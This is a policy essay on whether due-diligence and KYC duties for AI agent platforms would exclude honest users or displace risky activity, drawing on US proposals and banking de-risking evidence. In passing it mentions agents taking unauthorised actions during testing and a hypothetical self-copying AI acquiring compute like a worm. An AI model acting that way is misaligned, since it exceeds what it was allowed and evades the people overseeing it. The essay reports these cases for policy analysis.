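# Would due-diligence duties on AI agent platforms push risky activity out of sight?

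## The proposed duties and the argument against them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or paying for things, with little step-by-step instruction. It needs a model, a server to run on, software that directs its work and often a way to pay and log in. "Agent platform" is the general term for a business that supplies these.

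Lawmakers and researchers, mostly in the United States, have proposed that some of these businesses carry out due diligence on their customers. This means finding out who a customer is, judging the risk they pose, monitoring what they do and acting on warning signs. Banks have had such duties for decades, and in that time they have often closed the accounts of whole groups of customers. Some of those customers' activity reportedly moved into channels that nobody monitors. The fear is that duties on agent platforms would have the same result.

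That fear combines two harms, exclusion and displacement, which require separate evidence. Exclusion occurs when legitimate users lose access because of a duty or how providers respond to it. For example, a programmer might lose her coding agent because her provider stopped serving her country. Displacement occurs when activity continues with another provider or by another method after a duty takes effect, as when a fraudster carries on from a server whose owner asks no questions.

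### What each layer of a platform can see

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a machine-learning model together with the components that give it basic functions such as memory. For example, the owner of a small online shop might suspect that her checkout page leaks customers' details and ask an agent to find the fault, repair it and buy any software licence the repair needs. Her request goes first to the directing software, the program that keeps track of the job, decides what to send to the model and runs the commands that come back. The model might return a command to download the checkout page and test its forms. The directing software runs that command on a rented server, sends the result back to the model and gets the next command. This may repeat a hundred times. Towards the end, the agent signs in to a software vendor's site through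 an identity service and buys the licence through a payment company.

The model's provider can read the text that passes through the model, including the shop owner's request, the page's code and the commands. It can tell that somebody is probing a checkout page for security holes, but it can't easily tell whether that person owns the page. If the shop owner reaches the model through another company's directing software, that company is the provider's customer of record, and she may not appear in the provider's files.

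The host that rents out the server sees much less of the content. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) say a host knows from its orders and bills how many chip-hours a customer uses, what kind of cluster they run on, and how the chips connect to each other. It may also notice where connections come from and whether large amounts of data flow to a particular country. It can know all this without looking at the customer's code or data, and some hosts sell "confidential" computing that makes looking technically impossible. Egan and Heim concede that a host often cannot tell what a customer is using the machines for. They had large training clusters in mind, and a cheap server running one shop's agent gives off even fewer signals.

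Every request, command and result passes through the directing software, so whoever runs it can see the most. But that need not be a business. A user can run a free program of this kind on her own laptop, and then nobody outside sees the whole job. The payment company sees the least. It has probably checked her legal name, because financial rules already require it to, and it knows the amount, the time and the payee, but it learns nothing about the probing. Identity services vary. Chan and colleagues point out that some online accounts can be traced to a legal person and others only to a pseudonym.

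A thief probing the same page would leave nearly the same traces at the model and on the server as the owner. They differ in whether they have permission, which depends on who they are. This is a reason to link identity with conduct, but doing so is difficult in practice because the company that sees the conduct is often not the one that knows who the person is.

### Five things a duty may require

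A law that calls for due diligence may require as many as five different things of a provider:

- to identify customers, by collecting names, addresses and similar details;
- to verify those details against documents or registers;
- to monitor what accounts do;
- to report certain customers or events to an authority;
- to refuse, restrict or close some accounts.

Know your customer, or KYC, is the part of due diligence that establishes and verifies identity, though people often use the term for all of due diligence, as Egan and Heim do. The bank duties they use as a model require US financial institutions to run a customer identification programme, assess risk, find and verify a company's beneficial owners (the people who really own or control it), monitor accounts over time and report suspicious activity.

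Rules of this kind usually let providers do lighter due diligence on low-risk customers (simplified checks) and heavier due diligence on high-risk ones (enhanced checks), such as asking a company where its capital comes from. De-risking means dropping or refusing a whole group of customers instead of judging each one's risk.

Behavioural monitoring detects misuse from what an account does, whether or not anyone knows who owns it. For example, a provider can notice that an account is trying stolen passwords on thousands of websites and shut it down without learning whose it is. Requiring a passport gives every user who dislikes being identified an immediate reason to leave, while a duty to watch for password attacks gives such a reason mainly to people who plan them.

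### What is in force and what is only proposed

As of December 2026 the broad American proposals are still proposals. The duties in force are narrow, and they come from export control.

The most detailed scheme is the US Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal, published in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It covers "infrastructure as a service", which means businesses that rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. In the shop owner's case, it would cover only the host. Under the text archived in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a provider would have to collect a foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses used for access before opening an account, even for a free trial.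 It would also have to verify the identity of the customer and of anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of a corporate customer, and keep the records for two years after the account closes or falls out of use. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to do the same.

American customers are exempt, but everybody still faces some kind of check. A provider must first establish who is American, and must use "reasonable due diligence" to determine the true identity of anyone who claims to be.

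The proposal would also require providers to report to Commerce when a foreign customer trains a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks. For customers whose identity they cannot establish, providers would need written procedures setting out when to refuse an account, when to allow restricted use under closer watch and when to close the account. Commerce could order "special measures", including a ban or conditions on accounts for people in an entire foreign jurisdiction, if it found that a significant number of people there were using American cloud services for malicious activity. A country-wide refusal would then be the government's decision rather than a nervous provider's. However, a provider with an approved programme for deterring abuse could be exempted from the identity rules altogether.

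This proposal has stalled. AGORA lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy of the text collected in March 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the Commerce Department's 2026 rulemaking agenda, does not name it among the pending, long-term, completed or withdrawn rules. This is weak evidence, since a law firm's summary may omit some rules. Two political decisions are clearer signs. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, the one on AI, in January 2025, and his March 2026 cybersecurity strategy dropped the previous administration's plan for KYC at cloud providers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). There is no sign of a final rule or a formal withdrawal.

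Export control has moved in the opposite direction. A rule in the Federal Register (2026), in force since 15 January, lets companies apply to sell certain advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to buyers in China. The applicant must certify that the buyer will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and must list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A second rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already provide such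 access have 90 days to obtain a licence. To comply, an operator has to know who its large customers' parent companies are, so the rule in effect requires a customer check, although it does not name one.

Neither rule is close to covering an ordinary agent user. The November threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", Commerce's measure of computing power, and the January rule covers chips rated below 21,000 units each. It would take more than 570 of those chips to exceed the November threshold, and the shop owner needs only a small fraction of one.

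Congress is considering several bills. The Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote access to restricted technology, passed the House in January 2026 and still needed Senate approval. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) advised cloud companies to expect compliance to require enhanced due diligence and customer verification. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has backed two separate cloud measures. The first is a House draft dated 11 January, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026). It would require cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. If an entity linked to a "specified foreign entity", a category from tax law, was using the service, the provider would have to pass the result to the intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity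 agency. Commerce would ban such customers if it found them using the service for malicious cyber activity. The draft contains no general duty to monitor.

The second proposal, the House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), is much milder. It was introduced on 30 June as H.R. 9546, and its official title refers to "exceptions for notifications" to the government. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), a release from Josh Gottheimer's office, explains that companies generally may not disclose customer records to the government and that the bill would let them voluntarily report suspected misuse. In the same release, co-sponsor John Moolenaar speaks of requiring cloud platforms to verify "the identity of their users", but the release's description of the bill includes no such requirement.

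Two further bills concern agents by name, but neither would require platforms to check their customers. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, released on 29 June 2026, would vet the companies that offer agents. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) explains that a provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before its agents could represent users on large online platforms, defined as those with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers. The provider would also have to keep real-time records of what its agents did, protect users' data and avoid acting against users' interests, and it could lose its registration for violations. The large platforms would have to admit registered agents on fair terms and give reasons for any denial. Warner's office, in its summary *AI AGENT Act*, presents the registry as a list of trusted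 agents and the bill as a competition measure. Users of registered agents would gain a right of access, which works against exclusion, but agents outside the registry would have no such right. The draft had not been formally introduced as of 1 July. In September, Axios's *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reported that Warner had introduced a bill for independent bodies to vet agent vendors, which may be a later version of the same idea.

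The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Axios reported that month, comes from Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler. It followed incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions during testing. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, write guidance for organisations that deploy agents on their own systems. The guidance would cover keeping a continuous inventory of the agents, verifying what they do, and keeping unalterable logs of their actions. Most organisations could ignore it, though federal contractors would come under pressure to follow it. Because a standard of this sort covers the agents that a deployer such as a hospital or bank runs itself, it does not call for cloud companies to know their customers and gives no one a reason to turn a customer away.

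Outside the United States, China has gone furthest towards requiring users in general to identify themselves. Since January 2023, its rules on "deep synthesis" services, which generate text, images, audio and video, have required providers to verify users' real identities, for instance by telephone or identity-card number. Providers may not offer publishing functions to unverified users. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places duties on those who develop, supply and deploy AI systems but contains no general duty to identify customers.

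### The reasons for such duties

The Commerce Department argues that malicious activity is already hard to trace and that identifying customers would fix this. In the preamble to its 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes foreign hackers who rent American servers, carry out an attack and quickly move to replacement servers, often from another American provider. Investigators lose the trail because registration is temporary and servers are easy to replace. Foreign resellers may also keep no record of their customers, in which case a court order for the records produces nothing.

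Egan and Heim were concerned about a different danger, the training of very powerful models by people no government has noticed. At the time, export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips but not from renting them. Egan and Heim want hosts to identify customers whose use passes a threshold. They argue that this would show the government who is working at the frontier, build its expertise, and let it restrict particular customers, which is more precise than controlling chip sales. A host can also suspend cloud access at any time, which isn't possible with a chip that has left the country.

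Egan and Heim also tried to limit the burden of the checks. They suggest setting the first threshold at the amount of computation used for models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train, so that only a handful of customers would be checked and all of them could afford it. The proposal covers training models, not running them. It also excludes smaller models that raise biological or cyber risks, because covering them would collect too much information to be useful and burden industry too heavily. People who cite the proposal as a case for checking everyone who rents a server to run an agent are therefore stretching it. In one footnote that does bear directly on agents, Egan and Heim imagine an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to acquire computing power to copy itself. Such a system would find it harder to rent a machine if hosts had to confirm that each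 customer was a genuine legal entity.

Chan and colleagues start from the point that agents are not legal persons, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. They propose "identity binding", which means authenticating a person or company and linking that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to a driver. They expect three benefits. The first is accountability, since anonymity lets one person pose as many; they cite a man who fraudulently drew more than $10 million in royalties from Spotify by automating both the music and the listening. Second, people would deal more readily with an agent if they knew someone would answer for any harm it caused, as passengers accept lifts from strangers whose identity a ride-hailing company has checked. Third, courts could apply existing law, for example by treating the link as evidence that an agent made a contract on someone's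 behalf.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that any system for identity binding collects personal data, which can leak, and that reduced anonymity can endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and inhibit new ideas. They conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. The identity also need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for good cause, and an agent ID, a credential that links an agent to somebody answerable for it, could show other parties a pseudonym. They recommend the ability to link agents to people, "but not necessarily the requirement". Some AI companies have begun checking identities without being legally required to.

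These reasons are good as far as they go, but they share a weak assumption, that the people of most concern will either stay and submit to the checks or give up. In 2021, some commenters on an early version of the Commerce plan doubted this, writing that malicious actors are savvy enough to get around identity verification. Others warned that the special measures would send foreign customers to providers in other countries. Commerce recorded both objections in its preamble and responded mainly by trying to limit the cost to American businesses.

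### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case against due-diligence duties on agent platforms runs as follows.

1. Providers under a duty will refuse groups of customers instead of checking individuals.
2. Many of those refused are legitimate users.
3. Refused users, and dangerous users who want to avoid the checks, can find adequate substitutes.
4. The substitutes are less watched.
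5. The harm added by lost sight exceeds the harm the duty prevents.

The first premise is a prediction about business incentives. Egan and Heim could expect careful individual checks because the customers they had in mind spend millions. A company that earns a few dollars a month from each user cannot spend an hour on each user's papers, and if a mistake may bring a penalty, it is cheaper to stop serving whichever groups look troublesome. The strength of this incentive depends on the penalty, the cost of a check and the value of the customer, all of which a legislature can influence. If the first premise is true, the second follows fairly easily, because almost any group large enough to define by country, trade or type of document consists mainly of harmless people.

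Those two premises are enough to support the complaint about exclusion. If providers refuse honest users in large numbers, those users lose something even if no criminal moves to another platform. The loss would still be a harm if every substitute were useless or as closely watched as the platform they had left. A defender of a duty therefore cannot answer this complaint by showing that nobody has moved out of sight.

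Displacement does not depend on refusal. In avoidance, users leave by choice because they don't want to be identified, even though no provider has turned them away. If a law were designed so well that providers checked each person fairly and rejected only real criminals, the first two premises would be false. But a dangerous user who was asked for a passport could still close the page and go elsewhere, which would be enough to support the third and fourth premises. Even eliminating de-risking completely would therefore not stop displacement.

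Whether a substitute is "adequate" depends on the task. It might be a provider abroad or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own or rented machines. An attacker may accept a weaker model and an afternoon of setup, while the shop owner may give up. Export control offers one sign that determined customers look for other ways to get access. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that, until November, American rules did not stop data centres from offering remote use of chips to customers in countries where the chips themselves could not go without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the new rule is meant to prevent circumvention through data centres in third countries.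 In 2023, Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of American cloud services, partly because the customers would build their own capacity or find access elsewhere. They thought KYC would avoid this by being selective, and it may do so for customers who do not mind giving their names.

The fourth premise needs its own evidence, because a user who leaves one careful company for another is no harder to see. A less-monitored provider is one that neither identifies its customers reliably nor watches for misuse. Banking offers a mild example of changed behaviour. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and Egan and Heim recount how some customers evaded the report by splitting their transactions across days or accounts, a practice known as structuring. Because these customers still used banks, their activity stayed partly in view.

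The fifth premise is a comparison, and some invented figures show what its result depends on. Suppose 100 dangerous users are on supervised platforms and behavioural monitoring stops 50 of them, so 50 succeed. A new identity duty then drives away 40. Of the 60 who stay, checks and monitoring together stop 45, and 15 succeed. If all 40 who left also succeed, the total rises from 50 to 55 and the duty has made matters worse. If poorer tools defeat half of those who left, the total falls to 35 and the duty has helped, though this count ignores the honest users it shut out. Now suppose that monitoring had been stopping only 10 of the original 100. Then 90 were succeeding before the duty, and even the worse outcome of 55 is a large improvement, because driving users away from monitoring does little harm when it was stopping few of them.

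## Why banks drop groups of customers instead of checking each one

The first premise, that providers under a duty refuse groups instead of checking individuals, comes from banking, where simple arithmetic explains much of the behaviour. Suppose a small remittance firm, a shop that takes cash from migrants and sends it to their families abroad, wants a bank account. The bank's expected yearly profit from that account is:

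expected profit = m − c − pL

Here m is the yearly income from the customer, c is the cost of checks, p is the chance of a failure that regulators penalise despite the checks, and L is the penalty. Suppose m is $12,000, c is $7,000, p is 0.05 per cent and L is $8 million. The expected penalty, pL, is then $4,000, and the bank makes $1,000 a year. If L doubles to $16 million, the expected penalty rises to $8,000 and the bank loses $3,000 a year, even though nothing about the customer has changed. The bank loses money on the account once L exceeds $10 million.

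### From one account to a whole group

A bank might drop every firm of a certain kind because it can't tell which ones are risky. Suppose it has ten such firms as customers, and 0.05 per cent is their average risk. Nine are careful, with a p of 0.01 per cent, and the tenth is careless, with a p of 0.41 per cent. Even at the higher penalty, each careful firm would earn the bank $3,400 a year, while the careless one would cost it $60,600. The bank would close only the careless firm's account if it could identify it, but if it can't, it will expect to lose an average of $3,000 on each firm and close all ten accounts. It could pay for a deeper investigation, but the nine careful firms together earn it only $30,600, so it should not spend more than about $3,060 on investigating each of the ten.

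The money a bank can spend on checking one customer may not buy much. *Drivers & Impacts of Derisking* (Artingstall, Dove and colleagues, 2016), a study for Britain's financial regulator, puts the price of one intelligence report from an outside consultant at £7,000 to £20,000. Routine checks cost far less. At one large British bank, back-office compliance work cost £1 or £2 for a new personal customer and £6 or £7 for a small business, but more than £100 if a case went to a senior expert.

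A remittance firm takes more work because the bank has to examine the firm's own controls as well as its account. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, interviewed banks near the Mexican border for *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018). One had stopped serving "money services businesses", an American category that includes remittance firms, because it lacked the staff to review their compliance policies and visit their premises. Patrick McKenzie, a finance writer who advises the payments company Stripe, describes the typical business of this kind as a corner shop with a sideline in financial services. He explains in *Debanking (and Debunking?)* that many banks never build the enhanced-checks programme they would need to serve such shops. An owner who says he is honest may well be right, but the bank would still have to pay for the programme to serve him.

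The bank's gains and losses are also lopsided. If the firm turns out to be laundering money, the bank faces the whole of L. If the firm is honest, the bank gains at most m − c, which is $5,000 here. The families who receive the money may benefit a great deal, but they don't pay the bank for it.

In principle, the bank could charge risky customers more. Artingstall and colleagues found that bankers had little interest in doing this, even where customers might have been willing to pay, and called this reluctance a form of market failure. They added that criminals would no doubt pay for access too, so a customer's willingness to pay more is poor evidence of innocence.

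Banks also have to guess at p. One banker told Artingstall and colleagues that banks had 300 years of experience in measuring losses such as bad loans, but far less in measuring money-laundering risk, which typically costs a bank nothing until somebody penalises it. With no agreed method, banks score customers on their trade, the countries they deal with, the products they use and similar features. Most of these are features of groups, so a bank can score every customer separately and still refuse nearly everyone in a trade because they share the features that raise the score.

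The British study found roughly this. The researchers found no overt policy of refusing a whole sector on money-laundering grounds, and bankers insisted that they treated customers fairly and consistently. But the researchers thought this consistency was itself likely to produce de-risking. Once a customer's risk score exceeds the bank's limit, staff need solid evidence that the customer is safer than the score indicates, which comes close to proving a negative.

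Whether this counts as de-risking depends on the definition. Congress's definition, quoted in the law firm Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*, includes refusing even a single customer instead of managing the risk. The Treasury's, quoted in the same article, covers only "wholesale, indiscriminate decisions about broad categories of customers". A bank that scored each customer by trade and country could therefore say it was not de-risking in the Treasury's sense, while turning away almost the same people as a bank that refused whole categories.

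The formula simplifies how banks decide. Artingstall and colleagues report that banks do not explicitly calculate the likelihood of a large fine. Managers who fear personal liability may decide that a customer isn't worth the trouble. For a smaller bank, L may also be large enough to close it. One banker told GAO that his bank could do a large business in a border town but stayed out because the penalties for any compliance failings there could shut the whole bank. A bank facing that risk may refuse an account even when the expected profit is positive.

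### Customers the bank never meets

Spending more on checks only helps if it lowers p, and with a remittance firm it may not. The migrants give the firm cash, which it pools and sends on through its bank account. The bank can see the firm's name and the total, but the firm holds the information about who paid in. Artingstall and colleagues note that when third parties pay through an account like this, a bank may conclude that no amount of monitoring will reduce the risk, because it lacks the detail it would need.

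A border bank told GAO that it had stopped serving wholesalers that sold pallets of used clothing to many individuals who crossed from Mexico and paid in cash. The bank could not work out where such large volumes of cash came from. It could have dropped all these wholesalers without suspecting any particular one.

The same difficulty arises between banks. In correspondent banking, one bank holds an account for another so the second bank's customers can make payments abroad. The correspondent, often a large international bank, deals with the smaller bank and knows little about the people behind the payments. Regulators have said in general terms that a bank need not know its customers' customers. But Artingstall and colleagues found that large banks sometimes gave smaller ones lists of customer types they did not want to handle, and that the smaller banks reasonably feared losing their own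 accounts if they served those customers.

The World Bank's *The Decline in Access to Correspondent Banking Services in Emerging Markets* (2018) has similar evidence from developing countries. Its researchers visited eight countries, including Bangladesh, Mexico and Tonga, between April and November 2017. In almost all of them, correspondent banks had told some local banks to stop serving money transfer firms. For a local bank, L then includes losing access to foreign currency, even if no regulator ever fines it. Its customers might lose their accounts because of a decision by a foreign bank they had never dealt with.

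### What bankers think examiners want

American bank examiners usually review money-laundering compliance every 12 to 18 months. Official guidance tells banks to judge customers individually, but bankers also respond to what they believe their examiners expect. One border bank told GAO that it no longer opened accounts for money services businesses because it wanted to stay in good standing with its regulator. It added that these customers brought high risk "with very little reward". Another bank said its examiners' specific concerns made it feel pressured to close accounts arbitrarily.

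These expectations increase L, because a bad review harms a bank even without a fine. Examiners may return more often, stay longer or look harder. Unwritten expectations can also raise the bank's estimate of p, since it cannot be sure what would satisfy them. GAO cites a 2015 speech by Nathan Sheets, a senior Treasury official, who said banks had told his department that they closed accounts more because managing the risks had become too expensive than because they couldn't manage them. The banks also found the authorities' expectations unclear and unpredictable. Sheets said that a bank that took this perceived risk into account might find that it outweighed the gain from a new customer.

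Banks must report suspicious activity, but some bankers told GAO they had filed reports on activity they didn't think was suspicious, to avoid criticism from examiners. Of the 19 border banks GAO interviewed, three generally closed an account automatically after a set number of reports, ranging from one to four. At such a bank, an innocent customer could lose an account because an employee filed a report to protect the bank. The law also bars the bank from revealing that the report exists, so the customer may never learn which payment needed explaining.

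McKenzie describes another disincentive to checking customers individually. Banks write their own anti-money-laundering policies, and regulators can punish them for not following them, even if no rule required the step they missed. A bank that promises careful individual checks on remittance firms gives examiners more promises to test, and it can avoid much of this risk by refusing the firms.

It is hard to tell how much examiners pressure banks to close accounts. In January 2015 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the federal bank regulators, told its examiners to document every case in which they recommended or required a bank to close accounts. By December 2017 they had documented none. Bankers may have imagined or exaggerated the pressure, but examiners could also have hinted during visits without leaving a record, and the policy covered only one regulator's examiners.

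### HSBC's 2012 settlement

HSBC accepted the best-known penalty in December 2012. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*, the bank forfeited $1.256 billion and paid $665 million in civil penalties, about $1.9 billion in all. Its American arm had put Mexico in its lowest risk category from at least 2006 to 2009 and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican affiliate. At least $881 million in drug money passed through the American bank. The wider group also processed about $660 million in payments that broke American sanctions.

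HSBC says in *Restoring trust* (2021) that it later dropped customers, products and countries where it judged the risk of financial crime "too high to manage". In 2013 it closed the accounts of more than 40 diplomatic missions in Britain, including those of Papua New Guinea and the Vatican. Private Banker International's *HSBC closes accounts of 40 diplomatic missions in UK* (2013) links the closures to a programme of tighter screening, though HSBC declined to give a specific reason.

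Other banks seem to have become more cautious in response. A border bank told GAO that many banks in the region had stopped serving cross-border businesses because of one large enforcement action, which GAO identifies as the HSBC case. This is one bank's account of its competitors' motives, but several other banks told GAO that recent enforcement had made them more conservative about which businesses they accepted.

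According to Compliance Week, by the time HSBC's American bank settled, it had already ended 109 correspondent relationships for risk reasons, raised its anti-money-laundering spending about ninefold between 2009 and 2011, and increased the staff for that work nearly tenfold between 2010 and 2012. The fine cannot have caused these changes, but the prospect of one may have, because federal agents were investigating drug money in HSBC's Mexican accounts from 2008. After 2012, the settlement obliged HSBC to improve its controls under an outside monitor, so some of the later changes were legal commitments rather than voluntary responses to a higher L. HSBC's private bank also cut its coverage from more than 140 countries to 35 markets, but HSBC describes that as part of its response to a separate case, customers' tax evasion.

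HSBC closed embassies' accounts, but the penalty did not make it reliably careful. *HSBC moved vast sums of dirty money after paying record laundering fine*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes how the bank kept handling money for a Ponzi scheme during its five years of probation, even though its own staff had filed several suspicious activity reports about the scheme.

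The case therefore supports the modest claim that serious enforcement pushes a bank to leave business it considers risky. It is weaker evidence for the formula's p, the chance of a penalty *despite* the checks, because HSBC was punished for failing to carry out proper checks. If regulators only punished failures of that sort, a bank with decent controls would have little to fear from serving a remittance firm. Regulators have made this argument to bankers, pointing out that the fines were for serious failures in the banks' own controls and not for serving such firms. Artingstall and colleagues found no evidence that this reassurance had any particular effect. Banks outside the United States had some reason to doubt it, since they depended on access to American markets and their local supervisors could not bind American prosecutors.

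### Which cause mattered most

In 2023 the US Treasury published a strategy on de-risking, which Congress had ordered. It had consulted more than three dozen organisations, including charities, financial institutions and regulators. Rosenberg (2023) summarised the strategy in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking*, saying that profitability was "the primary factor" in banks' decisions. She added that profitability depends partly on a bank's resources and the cost of compliance. The other factors the Treasury listed were reputation, appetite for risk, unclear regulatory expectations and regulatory burdens, including sanctions.

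Lawyers who advise banks criticized the Treasury's account. Davis Polk objected that it played down soaring compliance costs and the risk of enforcement. Money Laundering News' *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) accused the department of lacking self-awareness at best, and argued that the costs really came from onerous rules, haphazard enforcement and examiners' expectations. The Treasury had acknowledged some of this. Wolf's *US Treasury releases first-ever “de-risking strategy” to address issue, private sector skeptical* quotes a passage in which banks say they tend to avoid customers who could expose them to "heightened regulatory or law enforcement action" unless they can manage the risk effectively.

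Much of this disagreement is about wording. Profit is m minus c and pL, so "profitability" and "regulation" are not rival explanations. The remittance firm loses its account at the higher penalty only because it brings in so little. A customer with the same c and p who paid the bank $500,000 a year would easily keep its account. The small firm would also be a good customer if the checks were cheap and there were no penalties. It is more useful to ask which of m, c, p and L changed.

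Banks faced several pressures at once. Woodsome, Ramachandran and colleagues (2018) explain in *Policy Responses to De-risking*, a report for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, that banks were responding partly to tougher enforcement. Some were also cutting costs after the 2008 financial crisis, which put low-margin business under pressure anyway. Artingstall and colleagues likewise describe a "perfect storm" in which banks had to hold more capital and more liquid assets just as compliance costs rose. Woodsome and colleagues concede that the evidence available in 2015 was mostly anecdotes, roundtable discussions and unrepresentative surveys, which could show that a problem existed but not how large it was.

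GAO has better figures. It surveyed a nationally representative sample of 406 banks, including all 115 that operated near the Mexican border, about their decisions from 2014 to 2016. An estimated 75 per cent of the border banks limited accounts for money services businesses or did not offer them. Banks could give several reasons for restricting risky types of business:

| Reason for limiting or refusing accounts | Border banks | Other banks |
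|---|---|---|
| Customer type fell outside the bank's risk tolerance | 88% | 82% |
| Customer type drew heavier regulatory oversight | 80% | 74% |
| Bank could not manage the risk, for example for lack of resources | 69% | 77% |

GAO treats the second reason as a possible sign of de-risking. Banks' reasons for closing existing accounts had more to do with the individual customer. Among border banks, an estimated 93 per cent had closed accounts over suspicious activity reports, and 80 per cent because customers failed to answer questions adequately. But 68 per cent also cited the reputation of that type of customer. On this evidence, banks judge groups most openly when deciding whom to accept, and look more at conduct once someone is a customer. The survey had a weighted response rate of only 46.5 per cent and relied on banks' own accounts of their motives.

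GAO also modeled branch closures statistically across all American counties with bank branches, without relying on banks' explanations. A county where banks filed 200 suspicious activity reports per billion dollars of deposits was about 8 percentage points more likely to lose a branch the following year than a county with no reports. Urbanization made a bigger difference, with highly urban counties about 22 points more likely to lose a branch than the most rural ones. This suggests that money-laundering risk affects where banks operate, but GAO could not separate the burden of the rules from the amount of crime in a county. Closing a branch is also a different decision from refusing a customer, and 6 of the 10 border bankers GAO asked about closures said compliance had played no part.

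The World Bank's interviews point to the same mixture of causes. Every banker interviewed said that correspondent accounts had become much more expensive to maintain, so they needed more transactions and fees to be worthwhile. But large banks still distinguished between customers within a country, dropping some local banks and training others. In one case, every foreign correspondent left a prominent bank after its top managers lost their jobs over money laundering and corruption, and the World Bank considered those departures justified. The first premise therefore doesn't hold in every case. One explanation is that a correspondent account can bring in enough to pay for a proper check on the customer, while a corner shop's account seldom does.

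Banks also drop groups of customers to protect their reputations, since a customer can embarrass a bank without exposing it to any penalty. Artingstall and colleagues found that some banks ruled out the defence industry on ethical or reputational grounds, and bankers told GAO that they had closed accounts for gambling and marijuana businesses.

Claims of political pressure are more recent, and mostly concern other kinds of customer. The venture capital firm co-founded by Marc Andreessen has argued that officials can use "debanking" against people and industries they dislike, particularly in cryptocurrency. McKenzie accepts that crypto companies have had real trouble getting accounts, but says, without giving figures, that banks drop the great majority of people for credit risk or operating costs. The OCC (2025), which regulates American national banks, reviewed nine large banks to look for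 customers refused because of their politics, religion or lawful business. Its head, Jonathan Gould, condemned the banks' "harmful debanking policies", many of which they had announced publicly. However, Banking Dive reported that the agency was still reading thousands of complaints to identify political and religious cases. The publicly announced policies against lawful industries are good evidence that banks refuse groups, but they do little to show that money-laundering duties are the reason.

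### Are the rules an excuse?

Some people doubt that the rules explain much. Artingstall and colleagues report that some in Britain saw the closure of small money transfer firms' accounts as a commercial decision, with money-laundering controls "used as an excuse". Banks have a motive to blame the rules, because it makes them look less callous than saying they dropped unprofitable customers, and it strengthens the case for lighter rules. Most of the evidence on why banks drop customers also comes from bankers.

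The compliance costs were real, and their size suggests they were more than an excuse for dropping customers. Artingstall and colleagues found that compliance staff had grown by 30 to 100 per cent in two or three years at the banks whose figures they knew. At one foreign bank, they estimate, the yearly compliance cost per customer rose from between £60 and £70 to more than £300 in less than two years. Part of that increase came from a fall in the number of customers, but the bank had also tripled its compliance staff. One large British bank felt it had too few compliance staff to monitor all its clients, so it accepted less risk.

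The sceptics still have a point, because several banks admitted that some of the new spending was "catch-up", which suggests that their earlier checks had fallen short and that the duty was expensive partly because they had put off meeting it. Whether a bank's explanation is sincere matters a good deal to a legislator, even though it makes no difference to the remittance firm. A bank that wanted to drop small customers anyway would keep refusing them after the government made the checks cheaper and the penalties smaller.

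## Who lost banking access, and where the money went

When a remittance firm loses its bank account, its customers still want to send money home. Some will switch to another licensed firm, some will use an informal channel, such as a relative carrying cash or a dealer who reports to nobody, and others will send nothing. Only the move to an informal channel clearly matches the concern that duties push activity out of sight, though writers on de-risking often don't distinguish between these outcomes.

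### Money transfer firms

The best-known closures came in 2013, when Barclays told about 250 British money transfer companies that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, the largest company sending migrants' money to Somalia, where almost no banks could receive transfers from abroad. Dahabshiil went to the High Court and argued that Barclays was abusing a dominant position, since most other large British banks had already stopped serving money transfer companies. In November 2013 the judge ordered Barclays to keep the account open until a trial. They settled in April 2014, Barclays gave Dahabshiil several more months to make other arrangements, and the company stayed in business.

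The list of closed accounts is good evidence that a bank may stop serving most firms in a trade at once. It doesn't show that money went underground, although people also cite it for that, because it doesn't record the transfers those firms' customers made afterwards.

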